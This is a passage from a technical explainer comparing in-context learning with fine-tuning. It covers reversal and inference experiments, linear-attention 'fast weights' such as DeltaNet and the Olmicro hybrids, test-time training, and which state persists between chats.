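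Another of Shen and colleagues' arguments is weaker. In a model of LLaMA-7B's size, the construction would make more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. However, von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and that the residual stream can be rotated without changing a model's behaviour. A model could therefore implement the same step with hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis for real language models.

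### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the stored weights, which affects every later query from every user of that copy of the model. The change lasts until someone replaces the weights, and the training text no longer has to be in the context. If fine-tuning could adjust only $W$ in the two-dimensional example, it would produce one matrix for all three queries, whereas a context can act as though each query had its own matrix.

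The two methods also generalise differently. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as training data or as context. One set was about fictional celebrities and included the fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". To test the model, the researchers gave it the description and asked for the name, reversing the order in which it had seen them.

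With the facts in its context, the model got nearly all of these questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing among the four possible names. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

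The difference makes sense because, when the fact is in the context, the name and the description each have their own tokens, so the model can retrieve either one when a question mentions the other. Training on the sentence only teaches the model to predict the description after the name.

Context also did much better than fine-tuning on simple logical inferences about made-up words, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The gap was smaller when the facts formed a large, connected hierarchy of categories. In that case fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy supported the reversed ones. When the only fact the training data gave about a category was its parent category, neither method did well on further questions about it.

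Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its context, then adding those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat in-context learning. So the weights can store the reversed facts, but ordinary training on the original sentences doesn't add them.

These results come from one old model and from invented facts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with artificial languages, where a set of rules determines which strings of symbols are valid. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings and tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, and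 the two methods did equally well on related languages. In-context learning also varied more from model to model and depended on which symbols the language used.

The studies test different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Reversing a fact means using one sentence in a new way, and it helps to have that sentence in the context. To learn a language's rules, a model has to extract a pattern from hundreds of strings, and many small adjustments to the weights can do this well.

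### A matrix that changes as the model reads

The implicit change of weights is only a description, but linear attention can store something similar for real. An ordinary attention head keeps the key and value of every past token. A head with linear attention can instead add them into a single matrix $S$. *OSDN* (2026), a paper on improving such layers, gives the basic rule as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

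where $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query at token $t$, and $o_t$ is the output. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes, and reading it gives the same result as going through all the past tokens, because $S_t q_t = \sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$.

$S$ is an activation, because the model computes it from the text with fixed weights. It also multiplies later vectors as a weight matrix would, so researchers call it "fast weights" and the trained parameters "slow" ones. For linear attention, Dherin and colleagues show that a context's effect is $d = \Delta q$, where the matrix $\Delta$ is the context's contribution to $S$. This matrix is the same for every query, unlike the change to the MLP.

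Simple addition causes trouble when the text corrects itself. Suppose a layer has the key (1, 0) for Rex and the values (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "uncle". After the text has called Rex first a dog and then an uncle, a query about Rex returns (1, 1), a mixture of both. DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, removes the old value before writing the new one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

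Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the old value to replace. With $\beta_t = 1$, the query returns (0, 1), and only "uncle" remains. Later text can therefore correct this memory, whereas an ordinary key-value cache keeps both entries for Rex.

The DeltaNet rule is also a step of gradient descent. The error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|S k_t - v_t\|^2$ measures how far the matrix's output for the new key is from the new value, and one gradient step of size $\beta_t$ on this error gives exactly the formula above. Here the computer actually carries out the step and stores the result. Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that makes old contents fade.

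The matrix has a fixed size, which limits how much it can hold. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, and storing more than that makes the items interfere. Designers therefore often combine these layers with ordinary attention. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes one such hybrid, in which the matrix holds a compressed history and attention over a short window handles exact local detail.

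Olmicro, which the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is an example. Its five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and use four Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary, the largest model needs an estimated 1.55 GiB of memory for a context of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB if every layer used full attention.

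The same summary lists Qwen3.5 among the newer hybrids. Three of the models David and Fomin tested on a redefined week were from that series, so the rings they found in those models may depend on running matrices as well as ordinary attention.

### Updating the weights during reading

Test-time training goes further and trains part of the network on the text it is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start from the fact that a prompt contains its own training data, since each token is the correct answer to a prediction from the tokens before it. In the simplest form, the model predicts token $x_t$, measures its error $\ell_t$ and updates its weights before going on:

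$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The researchers first tried this on a small transformer without attention layers, which normally can't use anything before the current token. Updating its weights let information from earlier tokens reach later predictions, and the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

That success depended on how Tandon and colleagues had trained the starting weights $W_0$. Ordinary training improves a model's predictions with its weights fixed, but doesn't train it to learn from a new text. They therefore also ran the updates on every training text, and adjusted $W_0$ to reduce the error that remained with the updates in place. When they omitted this step, the updates barely helped.

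The full-size model has 3 billion parameters and differs from the simple version in several ways. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and it updates its weights once per thousand tokens, which is faster and more stable. The updates change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that never changes, to protect what the model learned in training.

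With a context of 128,000 tokens, this model ran 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention. It also predicted text slightly better, and kept this advantage as the context grew, while models based on Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. The prediction scores average over all tokens, so they don't show how well the model recalls one exact detail from much earlier in the text. The researchers designed the model to compress the text rather than keep everything.

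In such a model, context no longer acts only through activations. Two identical vectors that enter the same late MLP at different points in a text can produce different outputs. This would also complicate the patching experiments in earlier sections. When researchers move a vector from one context to another in an ordinary transformer, the remaining layers have the same weights in both contexts. In this model the weights would differ too, so it would be harder to attribute a change in the answer to the vector.

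Other methods update different parts of the model. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) describes a method that processes the text once, keeps the keys and values fixed, and then trains only the query matrices on short passages from the text. This changes how the model attends to the text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) presents a method that writes the prompt into fast weights for later tokens to read. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier material during training, so that the slow weights learn to store what the model will need later. It applies this to DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and LaCT, three designs whose memory changes as they read.

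The table shows what happens in each case if the next text starts fresh.

| System | Changes during reading | Discarded afterwards | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Keys and values | Keys and values | All weights |
| Olmicro | Running matrices; keys and values in the full-attention layers | Both | All trained weights |
| Model by Tandon and colleagues | Some late MLP weights; recent keys and values | Both | The starting weights $W_0$ and all the fixed layers |
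| Query-only training | Keys and values, then query matrices | Both | The original weights |
| Fine-tuned model | Keys and values | Keys and values | All weights, including the fine-tuned ones |

The mathematics does not require each chat to start fresh. A service could save a running matrix or a set of updated MLP weights and load it for the user's next chat. Current products instead put saved notes back into the context, as sentences that the user can read, correct or delete. A running matrix mixes everything the model has read into the same numbers, so no entry in it corresponds to the sentence about Rex.
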